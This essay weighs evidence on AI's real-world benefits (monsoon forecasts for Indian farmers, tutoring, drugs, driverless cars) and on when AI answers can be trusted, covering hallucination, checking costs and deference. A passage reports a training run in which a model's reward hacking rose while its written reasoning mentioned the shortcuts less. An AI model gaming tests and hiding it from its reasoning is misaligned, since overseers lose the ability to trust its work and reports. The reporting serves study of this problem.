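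Later versions of the case come with more conditions. In January 2026 Amodei published a sequel about the risks, in which he doubts that social and political systems are mature enough to handle AI's power, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is optimistic about what AI can do for poor countries without assuming anything like Amodei's millions of AI researchers, and recommends small, cheap tools that suit local conditions. According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), AI could let these countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments act quickly to improve electricity, internet access, skills and institutions.

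### The case for slower change

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject both utopian and catastrophic forecasts. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so they don't mean the word as an insult. They base their argument about timing on three stages in the spread of a technology. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think most recent progress in generative AI has been invention, with diffusion still a long way off. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, adds that tests of a model don't measure whether products built on it are useful.

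Both sides agree that the outside world limits what AI can do, but they disagree about how far a very capable AI could get around those limits. Amodei expects it to do so more and more, for example by inventing laboratory methods that give faster answers than experiments on live animals. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that superintelligent AI would bring much greater changes, and suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

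The World Bank finds that ChatGPT reached its users much faster than the internet did. But people can open an account in a minute, while a school system may need years to change how it teaches, so sign-ups are a poor guide to how soon the larger benefits will arrive. Cases with measured outcomes are more informative.

### From a monsoon forecast to a family's meals

Many Indian farmers have to decide when to sow before they know when the monsoon will arrive. If they sow after the first showers and a dry spell follows, the crop may fail, but if they wait too long, they lose part of the growing season. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted 38 million farmers in 13 states AI-based forecasts of when the rains would start in their area.

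A forecast is useful to a farmer only if it improves on what she already knows. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, explain why the usual test of a forecast can be misleading. Historical records for one region give a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June, but that figure includes the years in which they had already started. A farmer who can see that it hasn't rained yet can exclude those years, which raises the chance to 42%. (The two figures imply that the rains are still to come on 26 June in about 21% of years, and 9 divided by 21 is roughly 42%.) Comparing an AI model with the 9% figure will therefore exaggerate its value to her.

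By this stricter standard, the AI weather models were not good enough on their own to send to farmers more than a week ahead. The researchers combined two of them with the historical records, giving a predicted wet spell more weight at times of year when it was likely to last. On a standard measure of error in probabilities, the combined forecast did about 15% better than the farmer's own expectation at one week and was still slightly better at four weeks. In 2025, the monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. The combined forecast correctly predicted this unusual pause.

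The forecast then has to arrive in time. In seven of the 28 areas covered, the rains that matter for crops had started before the ministry sent any messages. Farmers also have to understand a message about probabilities. The researchers chose probabilities rather than a simple instruction to sow or wait because a 30% risk of a false start may be acceptable to a farmer whose wife has a salaried job but not to one who would go hungry if the crop failed.

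Many farmers seem to have acted on the messages. In telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, between 31% and 52% said they had adjusted their planting decisions, according to a minister's reply to parliament quoted in New Kerala's *How AI is Transforming Indian Farms*. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have changed their plans anyway when the rains stalled. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes an experiment in the state of Odisha, where researchers randomly chose some areas to receive recorded phone calls as well as texts. Both groups got the texts, so the experiment measures only the effect of adding calls.

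The best evidence on how forecasts affect farmers' lives comes from an earlier randomised trial in Telangana, which used a forecast from Germany's Potsdam Institute, not the 2025 AI system. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India* reports that researchers gave the forecast to households in 100 villages and compared them with households in 100 others that didn't get it. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted 22% less land, while those who learned that the rains would come earlier planted 21% more. After the harvest, families with the forecast were eating about 7% more per person, and a combined measure of their economic welfare was 0.06 standard deviations higher.

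The effect is small, but J-PAL puts it at four times the effect of emergency loans in another study. The effect was on food, assets and savings, so we can only infer that people suffered less. That seems a fairly safe inference for a poor family that had been going short of food.

The forecast in the Telangana trial was very accurate that year, but severe floods hit the area, so farmers who had planted more did not reliably earn more. When the researchers checked the forecasting method against the past 50 years, it was right only about 73% of the time. A farmer who borrows to plant extra cotton in a year when the forecast is wrong could end up worse off than if she had never received it. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, suggest combining forecasts with insurance, which covers part of a farmer's losses. Insurance alone led over-optimistic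 farmers in the trial to invest more in a season when the forecast would have led them to invest less.

Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't judge a forecast by one season's harvest. A cautious farmer might respond to a warning by buying drought-resistant seed that yields less in a normal year. If the year turns out normal, her harvest will be smaller, even though the protection may have been well worth having. Aitken and colleagues propose checking whether farmers change their decisions. This is reasonable if farmers understand the forecast, but a farmer who mistakes a probability for a certainty will also change her decisions.

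According to the Innovation Commission (2025), sending the forecasts cost less than half a US cent per farmer, or under $200,000 for all 38 million. At that price, even a tiny average benefit would justify the messages. The commission also cites benefits of up to $141 per farmer, but that figure comes from trials, not from the 2025 programme.

India's weather service has since launched its own AI forecast, which covers 3,196 administrative blocks and extends up to four weeks ahead (Mukherjee, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, 2026). A month later, the country was nearly 40% short of its normal monsoon rainfall (The Straits Times, *India monsoon starts almost 40% short as El Nino curbs rain*, 2026). In a year like that, a forecast can save a farmer from wasting seed, but it can't make up for the lack of rain.

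### Tutoring and business advice

Individual tutoring helps children learn, but few poor countries can afford enough tutors. A review of randomised trials of AI tutoring in China, Ghana, Nigeria, Türkiye and the United States, described by the World Bank, found that, on average, 30 sessions raised learning by 0.12 standard deviations. If we picked one tutored and one untutored pupil at random, the tutored pupil would do better about 53% of the time. The Bank also equates the gain with at least 0.56 years of schooling. That sounds much larger, but both descriptions can be accurate because the conversion assumes that pupils gain only about 0.2 standard deviations in an ordinary school year.

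The African results were better than average, at 0.36 for mathematics in Ghana and 0.31 for overall scores in Nigeria. But the Nigerian pupils used the chatbot in after-school sessions with a teacher, which the comparison pupils didn't have, so some of the gain may have come from the extra lessons. The review also covers only a few pilot programmes, and the World Bank warns that the published results may overstate the average effect. Pupils with unrestricted access often use AI to skip practice, which can leave them knowing less.

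AI may do more for some students by taking work off their teachers. In a Brazilian experiment, software marked students' essays and teachers spent more time discussing structure and argument with the class. The students did better in a university entrance exam. In Chile, an advice tool for university applicants increased placement in higher-ranked courses by 20%. Some of that gain may have come from displacing other applicants, since good courses have a limited number of places.

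*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes a field experiment in which a random group of small business owners in Kenya could get advice from an assistant based on GPT-4. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

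The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different suggestions. A struggling shopkeeper who hears that she could cut prices, advertise or stock something new may pick the price cut and lose the little profit she had. A more successful one may know that her customers care more about opening hours. The health workers in Nigeria had a similar difficulty and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the AI suggestions that would improve their care. Comparisons between subgroups are less reliable than a trial's main result, so the exact percentages may differ elsewhere. But if the pattern is real, AI advice could widen the gap between people who are already doing well and those who aren't, even when everyone has the same access.

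### AI-designed drugs

Drug discovery is central to Amodei's case. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a trial of rentosertib for a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI to identify the protein to target and design the molecule. The trial randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients who took the highest daily dose as a single dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

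The result is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 people and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. Only a larger and longer trial can show whether patients live longer or climb stairs more easily. Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib is further along in testing, and the company announced successful phase 3 trials in December 2025. Its discoverers relied heavily on physics simulations of molecules as well as machine learning, so it is debatable whether AI designed it.

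So far, this evidence fits the slower view. AI can shorten the search for a molecule, but patients still have to take it for months while researchers watch what happens. The evidence doesn't refute Amodei's prediction, which concerns systems that would run the whole research process and find much better drugs. If he is right, we should start to see drugs with effects large enough to prove in small trials.

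### Driverless cars

Driverless cars may already be preventing many injuries. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance, based on more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo produced the figure itself, and it depends heavily on how well the company matched the human drivers to the roads its cars use. Still, a reduction this large would be hard to explain by imperfect matching alone.

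The evidence on deaths is much weaker. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect human drivers to have only about three over that distance. Even cars that halved the risk could easily have had two or three deaths by chance.

Cars that are safer on average can still fail in new ways. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the company had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which had no fix yet. Human drivers rarely make these mistakes, and one software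 fault can affect a whole fleet at once. But banning the cars would not make anyone safer if their passengers went back to more dangerous human drivers.

Driverless taxis do little for most people at risk on the road. The World Health Organization estimates that traffic crashes kill about 1.2 million people each year, roughly nine in ten of them in low- and middle-income countries. Many are pedestrians or motorcyclists on roads where no company runs driverless taxis.

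### Distant strangers and laboratory animals

A person can also use AI to reduce someone else's suffering. Amodei writes that as an early donor to GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, he learned that some health charities are far more effective than others. If one charity relieves ten times as much suffering per dollar as another, moving $100 from the weaker charity to the stronger one does as much good as giving the weaker one an extra $900. An assistant could make such comparisons easy for people who would never read an evaluator's report.

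The benefit depends on donors changing where they give, and many choose a charity because of a relative's illness or a friend's sponsored run. The assistant would also mostly repeat what evaluators have already found, so the evaluators would deserve much of the credit. If it got the evidence wrong, it could lead donors to give to a worse charity.

AI could replace some experiments on laboratory animals. Before people take a new drug, developers usually test whether it is toxic to animals, and these tests can cause severe pain. AI models trained on past results can predict some toxic effects from a drug's chemical structure. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced plans to phase out its animal testing requirement for antibody drugs and some others, partly in favour of AI models and human cells grown in the laboratory.

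Replacing an animal test only makes sense if the new method protects patients at least as well. That standard is lower than people may assume, because many drugs that look safe in animals later fail in people. But AI could also increase the number of experiments. If it helps companies find ten times as many promising molecules, and each one still has to be tested on animals, more animals will suffer even if each drug needs somewhat fewer of them. Rentosertib was tested on animals before any patient took it.

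### Lost jobs, and people the benefits miss

AI also takes away some people's work, and unemployment usually lowers well-being by more than the lost income explains. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That count may include cuts that companies would have made anyway, but it also leaves out people who were never hired. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, mostly because of missing hires, according to a report covered in Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), which names AI only as a possible cause. Call centre employment worldwide is 5.3% below its 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026). The World Bank puts the share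 of jobs at risk from generative AI at 14.2% in rich countries and 4.5% in poorer ones. A cheaper service for millions of customers doesn't cancel out a year of unemployment for the person who used to provide it, particularly if we give suffering extra weight.

Poor countries have fewer office jobs to lose to AI, but they are less able to use the tools. According to the World Bank, nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access, so an AI tutor is no use in most of them. Text messages avoid part of this problem because many more people in developing countries own a basic mobile phone than a smartphone, which is probably one reason the monsoon forecasts reached so many farmers. In early results from Telangana, Burlig and colleagues found that the farmers who had been worst off gained the most profit from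 the forecast.

Even so, the ministry sent its messages to farmers registered with government programmes, and PxD notes that the main programme supports farmers who hold land. Labourers who work in other people's fields are often poorer, and they would not have been on that programme's list. A landowner who learns that the rains will be late and plants a fifth less may save money but hire fewer labourers.

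## When can an AI's answer be trusted without checking it?

Advice, a diagnosis or a forecast usually helps only if it is right or someone catches the error in time. A language model's mistakes are hard to notice because they read just like its correct answers. But checking every answer would use up most of the time the model saved, so people need to know which answers to check and what can reasonably replace a check.

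### Why language models state falsehoods fluently

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time. In May 2025, the researchers asked it for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

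Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, trace such hallucinations to both stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns what text is likely. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model that has processed enough text rarely gets them wrong. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so if Adam Kalai's birthday never appeared in the training data, a model can learn that "Adam Kalai was born on" should end with a date but can only guess which one. The resulting sentence is fluent but almost certainly false.

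The paper makes this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, which is telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them random falsehoods. Any language model can sort this pile, because it assigns a probability to every statement and we can treat those above a cutoff as true. Kalai and colleagues prove that

rate of false statements when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − two corrections.

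The first correction is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, as a question about someone's birthday does. The second is small when the model is well calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things are true. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Pre-training tends to produce good calibration. If sorting is no better than tossing a coin, the sorting error rate is a half, and nearly everything the model writes on the subject will be false.

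We can roughly predict how often a model will be wrong from its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training. This follows from Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many species just once this year probably has many more still to see. Because Einstein's birthday appears so often, models seldom get it wrong. Real training data contains many mistakes, but models would make these errors even if it contained none.

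Developers could use post-training to teach a model to reply "I don't know", but the tests they use to compare models mostly discourage it. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for that reply. On such a test, a model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. Human raters can make this worse because, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

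Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state how confident a model should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model with an 80% chance of being right would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), while one with a 95% chance would gain half a point.

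Some researchers think hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the correct answer on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. These claims are compatible, since "I don't know" doesn't match the correct answer either. A system can avoid falsehoods by leaving enough questions unanswered, but a developer who wants a popular assistant has little reason to go that far. Still, the testing company Artificial Analysis found in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that fewer hallucinations were one of two main reasons for that model's gains over Google's earlier ones.

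### How often everyday answers are wrong

Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, researchers asked seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, common voter questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on some stated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About one in three answers from Claude was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT.

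Language models are likely to get voting rules wrong. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) points out that deadlines, polling places and postal ballot procedures differ between states and often between counties, and change with every election. A county's current deadline may appear on only a few web pages, alongside others that give the deadline from two years ago. Searching the web helps, but an AI service that finds an old page will give the old date.

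Assistants also make many mistakes about the news. In a test by the company Forum AI, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other topics. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In all, 90% of the election answers failed, but that figure also counts bias and poor choice of sources, which are much more a matter of judgement. Chatbots' answers about health can be unsafe too, as in the test on diabetic nerve pain.

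Such tests don't clearly show whether assistants are becoming more reliable. The 13.9% figure can't be compared directly with the results of an early 2024 test, in which testers rated more than half of five models' answers to voters' questions inaccurate, according to Fortune (2024), because the questions and graders were different. In a regular test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their replies to news questions in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026).

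The chance that a particular answer is wrong depends on the question, so it can differ from these percentages. An assistant will almost certainly be right about the boiling point of water but may be wrong about a county's rules for postal votes. A user can start from the published error rates and adjust them upwards for facts that are local, recent, obscure or dependent on personal details.

### When a check is worth its cost

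Suppose a tenant moves out of a flat and her landlord keeps the £2,000 deposit. An AI assistant tells her she has no claim to it. She could accept this answer or spend an hour checking it.

Four quantities affect the decision. Let *p* be the chance that the answer contains an error that matters, *d* the chance that the check would catch it, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* the cost of checking in time, money and trouble. If she doesn't check, she loses *p* × *L* on average. If she does, she pays *c* for certain and suffers the loss only when the answer is wrong and the check misses it, so her average cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is cheaper when

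*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose there is a 5% chance the assistant is wrong about the deposit, an 80% chance that an hour's research would reveal the error, and she values the hour at £20. The expected benefit of checking is 0.05 × 0.8 × £2,000 = £80, four times the cost, so she should check. At these odds, checking is worth the hour only if she could lose more than £500. If the landlord had kept only £100 for cleaning, the expected benefit would be £4, and she would do better to spend the hour on something else.

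The "error that matters" in the rule excludes harmless mistakes, so the relevant figure for the voting questions is closer to 5.9% than to 13.9%. Looking up a deadline on a state's official website takes a couple of minutes and would catch nearly every error. If we value those minutes at a dollar and put *d* at 0.95, the check is worthwhile for anyone who would pay more than about $18 to avoid losing their vote.

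The numbers in the rule are often guesses, but people can still use it to decide many cases, because *L* varies far more than the other quantities. A disappointing film wastes an evening, while the wrong dose of a medicine can kill, and a tenfold error in *p* won't change the decision in either case. The rule assumes that a person who discovers an error can still avoid the loss, so the check has to come before the money leaves the account. It also leaves out false alarms, in which a check leads someone to reject a correct answer. And an average is a poor guide for someone who could not recover from the loss, so a tenant who needs the £2,000 for her next deposit should count it as more than £2,000.

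### Why the people who need help most are least able to check

A housing lawyer who got the same answer about the deposit might spot a mistake in a few minutes, but the tenant may not know which law applies, which websites are reliable or what a mistake would look like. In the table, the chance of an error is 5% and the loss is £2,000 for everyone. The other figures are invented. The last column shows what each person loses on average if they follow the rule, including the cost of any check.

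| Who has the answer | Chance of catching an error (*d*) | Cost of checking (*c*) | Expected benefit of checking | Worth checking? | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Housing lawyer | 0.9 | £5 | £90 | Yes | £15 |
| Tenant on her own | 0.3 | £60 | £30 | No | £100 |
| Tenant with an advice line | 0.8 | £20 | £80 | Yes | £40 |

The tenant on her own is right not to check, because she would spend £60 worth of effort for an expected benefit of £30. But her average loss is then more than six times the lawyer's, even though both got the same answer from the same assistant. An advice line helps her because it makes checking take less effort and more likely to work. Telling her to "always verify important information", as many services do, doesn't help her much.

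The gap is probably wider in practice, because *p* also depends on the person asking. A lawyer would mention that the landlord never registered the deposit, but the tenant might leave this out, not realising that it matters. People in the British trial by Bean and colleagues often left out medical details in the same way.

Innovating for the Public Good also tested some of its voting questions in Spanish. The AI services refused, returned an error or gave no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Only 15% of the Spanish answers' citations to official sources led to a page in Spanish. A voter who reads little English would therefore get fewer answers and find them harder to check.

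The people who can easily check an AI assistant's answers are often those who could have managed without it. People without a lawyer, a doctor or a well-informed friend have the most to gain from an assistant, but they are also the least protected when it is wrong. This weakens the common defence that users can always check an imperfect assistant's answers.

### What can take the place of a full check

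Some answers are hard to find but easy to test. Solving a crossword clue may take an hour, but when someone suggests a word, we can quickly see whether it fits. The clearest case is a mathematical proof that a computer can check. An AI system can write a proof in the formal language of a program such as Lean, which accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it doesn't matter how often the system hallucinated along the way. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but that is usually much less work than checking the proof.

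Few everyday questions have answers that a user can test completely, though she may be able to test parts of them. She can try a spreadsheet formula on a row where she already knows the result. She can also add up the figures in a proposed budget, but she can't test in the same way whether the budget suits her family.

When nobody can check an answer in advance, a track record can help. Metaculus, a forecasting site, regularly compares AI forecasting programs with professional forecasters on questions whose answers become known later. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

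This is strong evidence that the best bots have become good at forecasting, but the result is for a team of ten bots. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot, so someone who asks a single assistant whether house prices will fall may get a less accurate forecast than the team's.

A good score can also come from copying other people's predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a similar claim about another test, in which the human competitors are people with exceptional forecasting records. But some of that test's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecasters can see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had done worse than this price, and that none had clearly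 beaten it. A program that copied the price would therefore have looked very skilled. It would be useful to someone asking about an event with a busy market, but not to someone asking about an event nobody has bet on.

Many assistants now cite sources, which can make checking much faster. A user who would have spent 20 minutes searching can open a link and read one paragraph. But citations are weak evidence that an answer is correct. The AI services in the election study gave about ten citations per answer on average, yet 5.1% of all answers contained a clear factual error. A cited page may be out of date or may not support the sentence next to it, or a better source may exist. States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

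The easiest check is to ask a second model, but this helps less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. If each model has a 10% chance of being wrong on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time, and an answer they agree on has about a 1.2% chance of being false. If both learned from the same outdated web pages, so that the second is wrong half the time when the first is wrong, that chance rises to about 5.6%. The chance that the second model exposes an error by the first, *d* in the rule, falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

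Kalai and colleagues give an example of each kind. When they asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong. Comparing the answers would have shown that at least two of the models were guessing. But when they asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", where it occurs once, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and models from two other companies did about as badly. A newer DeepSeek model, which spelled the word out letter by letter before answering, got it right.

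Disagreement between models is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is only mildly reassuring. The same is true of asking one model the same question several times in fresh conversations, which would have exposed the invented birthdays. Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In the Metaculus comparison, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, far more than the ten best did.

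### Why confidence and written reasoning are weak evidence

How sure an AI assistant sounds is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that many wrong or biased answers in the Forum AI test came with a confidence that made them more misleading. People often judge whether someone knows the answer by how sure they sound, which works fairly well with a friend because they have heard the friend be wrong before and know how she talks when she is unsure.

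Models carry some usable information about their own reliability. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models' probabilities are reasonably accurate on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But users normally see only the words, which post-training has shaped to please raters and score well on tests. OpenAI's charts, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training but less so after later training. A phrase like "I'm certain" may therefore reflect what raters liked more than the chance of an error.

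Many assistants also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its conclusion. One reason for doubt comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which describes a small training run that put pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The researchers looked at reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem.

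*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from a training run that put pressure on the model's reasoning. Over the course of training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the pressure probably caused the change.

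The percentages show that training can make a model's reasoning look cleaner while the behaviour behind it gets worse. Even before the pressure had taken effect, the reasoning left out about one shortcut in nine. But the run was not part of any model that Google released, and taking a shortcut in a training exercise is very different from answering a question about a deposit. The percentages don't measure how often an assistant's explanation to a tenant is misleading.

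Written reasoning is useful when a reader can test the steps, whether or not the model used them to reach its answer. If an assistant explains that a landlord had 30 days to return a deposit and took 45, the tenant can look up the limit and count the days. If it explains only that "courts generally side with landlords in such cases", she has another claim to check.

### Why advice about how to live is hard to verify

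Suppose a recently divorced man asks an assistant whether he should move back to his hometown. The assistant asks sensible questions, goes through the advantages and suggests that he should. Here *L* could be very large, but he can't look up the answer, and a second model would have no more information about his future than the first.

Acting on the advice won't settle the question quickly either. He might enjoy the first month because everything is new, or hate it because he hasn't unpacked. A year later he may be happier, but he may also have a new job by then, and more time will have passed since the divorce. He can't compare that year with the one he would have had if he had stayed.

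A user can tell at once whether a conversation felt helpful, but that is a poor guide to whether it helped. GPT-4o's personal advice did no more for people than a chat about hobbies, and the food-diary messages people preferred did little or nothing for their diets. It took a comparison group to show this, because no single participant could have worked it out from their own experience.

Developers face the same difficulty, because they seldom learn how the move turned out. Forecasters can build a track record because each question has a clear answer on a known date. Nobody keeps such a record for advice about divorce, friendship or changing careers, and people would find it hard to agree on what counted as a correct answer. A long trial with a suitable comparison group can measure whether an assistant's advice helps people on average, but it can't show whether this man should move.

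He can check parts of the answer, though, such as what flats cost in the town, how long the drive to his daughter's school takes and whether his employer would let him work from there. The assistant may have got one of these facts wrong. He can also make a mistake less expensive by renting a room there for two months before he sells his flat. Before he goes, he could write down what he hopes will change, such as having dinner with his brother every week. If he has seen his brother only twice by the end of the two months, he will know that this hope wasn't met, which the assistant couldn't have told him beforehand.

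## What happens when people hand their judgement to an AI?

Deference means adopting an AI system's answer or choice in place of one's own judgement. It is already common, and most people in the British trial of everyday advice said they had followed the advice. People who can't check an AI assistant's answer may still benefit from following it, as they usually do when they rely on pharmacists and weather forecasters. Deference can prevent mistakes, but people may also lose the ability to notice mistakes or to work out what they want.

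### The case for deference

Suppose a woman is settling her late father's taxes and has to answer 100 yes-or-no questions. On her own she would get 70 right. An AI assistant would get 90 right, and its mistakes would be unrelated to hers.

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She is right | 63 | 7 |
| She is wrong | 27 | 3 |

If she always follows the assistant, she gets 90 right instead of 70. She would still get only 70 if she overruled it whenever they disagreed. They disagree on 34 questions, and the assistant is right on 27 of those, or 79%. To do better than 90, she has to find some of the seven questions where only she is right without wrongly overruling the assistant on as many of the others. For that she needs a specific reason to doubt an answer, such as remembering that she never told the assistant about a flat her father rented out.

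The argument for deferring to a statistically better system is strong, and people who worry about AI sometimes pass over it too quickly. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) warns about uncritical reliance on AI but accepts that deferring to such a system can be the best choice. However, the argument depends on conditions that often aren't met.

An AI assistant's average accuracy may not apply to the question at hand. Suppose a woman has 100 tax questions, of which 80 are routine and 20 are unusual. The assistant gets 78 of the routine ones right but only 12 of the unusual ones, while she would get 70% of either kind right on her own. She would do best to follow the assistant on the routine questions and trust herself on the unusual ones, which would give her 92 correct answers, but she has to be able to tell which questions are unusual. Someone with only unusual questions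 would do better without the assistant, even though it is right 90% of the time overall.

She also needs some way to notice if the assistant gets worse. Suppose a change in the law cuts its accuracy from 90% to 60%. If she is still right 70% of the time on her own, her disagreements with it rise from 34 to 46 per 100 questions, which she might notice. But if years of following it have reduced her accuracy to 55%, her disagreements rise only from 46 to 49. She would then need someone else to tell her that the assistant had become unreliable.

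The argument is weakest for questions about a person's own values. A man who is offered a better-paid job far from his children can ask an assistant about salaries and train times, but how much an evening with his children is worth to him depends on what he cares about. He could still be wrong about it, since people often mispredict what will make them happy, and a system with years of his messages might predict better than he can whether he will regret the move. But its evidence would have to come from his own choices and reactions, and his choices reveal less about him if he has let the assistant make most of them.

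### Experiments in which the AI was wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead people to act on bad advice, as when a driver follows the satnav onto a flooded road, or to miss a problem because no alarm went off. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research by Klingbeil and colleagues in which merely knowing that advice came from an AI could make people rely on it too much in risky decisions, even when the advice conflicted with other information they had or with their own interests.

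But people don't always defer. The Kenyan clinical officers seldom followed AI Consult's red alerts in full, though most of the alerts were sound. The officers had training, a patient in front of them and responsibility for the result. Someone alone who asks a chatbot an unfamiliar question has less to check its answer against.

Shaw and Nave tested that situation with puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. In a classic one, five machines make five widgets in five minutes. How long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the intuitive wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

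People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on only about half of the puzzles, but when they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80%.

The assistant was wrong about half the time, but people who had it still solved around 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than those without it. Their confidence rose more than their accuracy. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone, and those who had received more wrong answers were not noticeably less confident.

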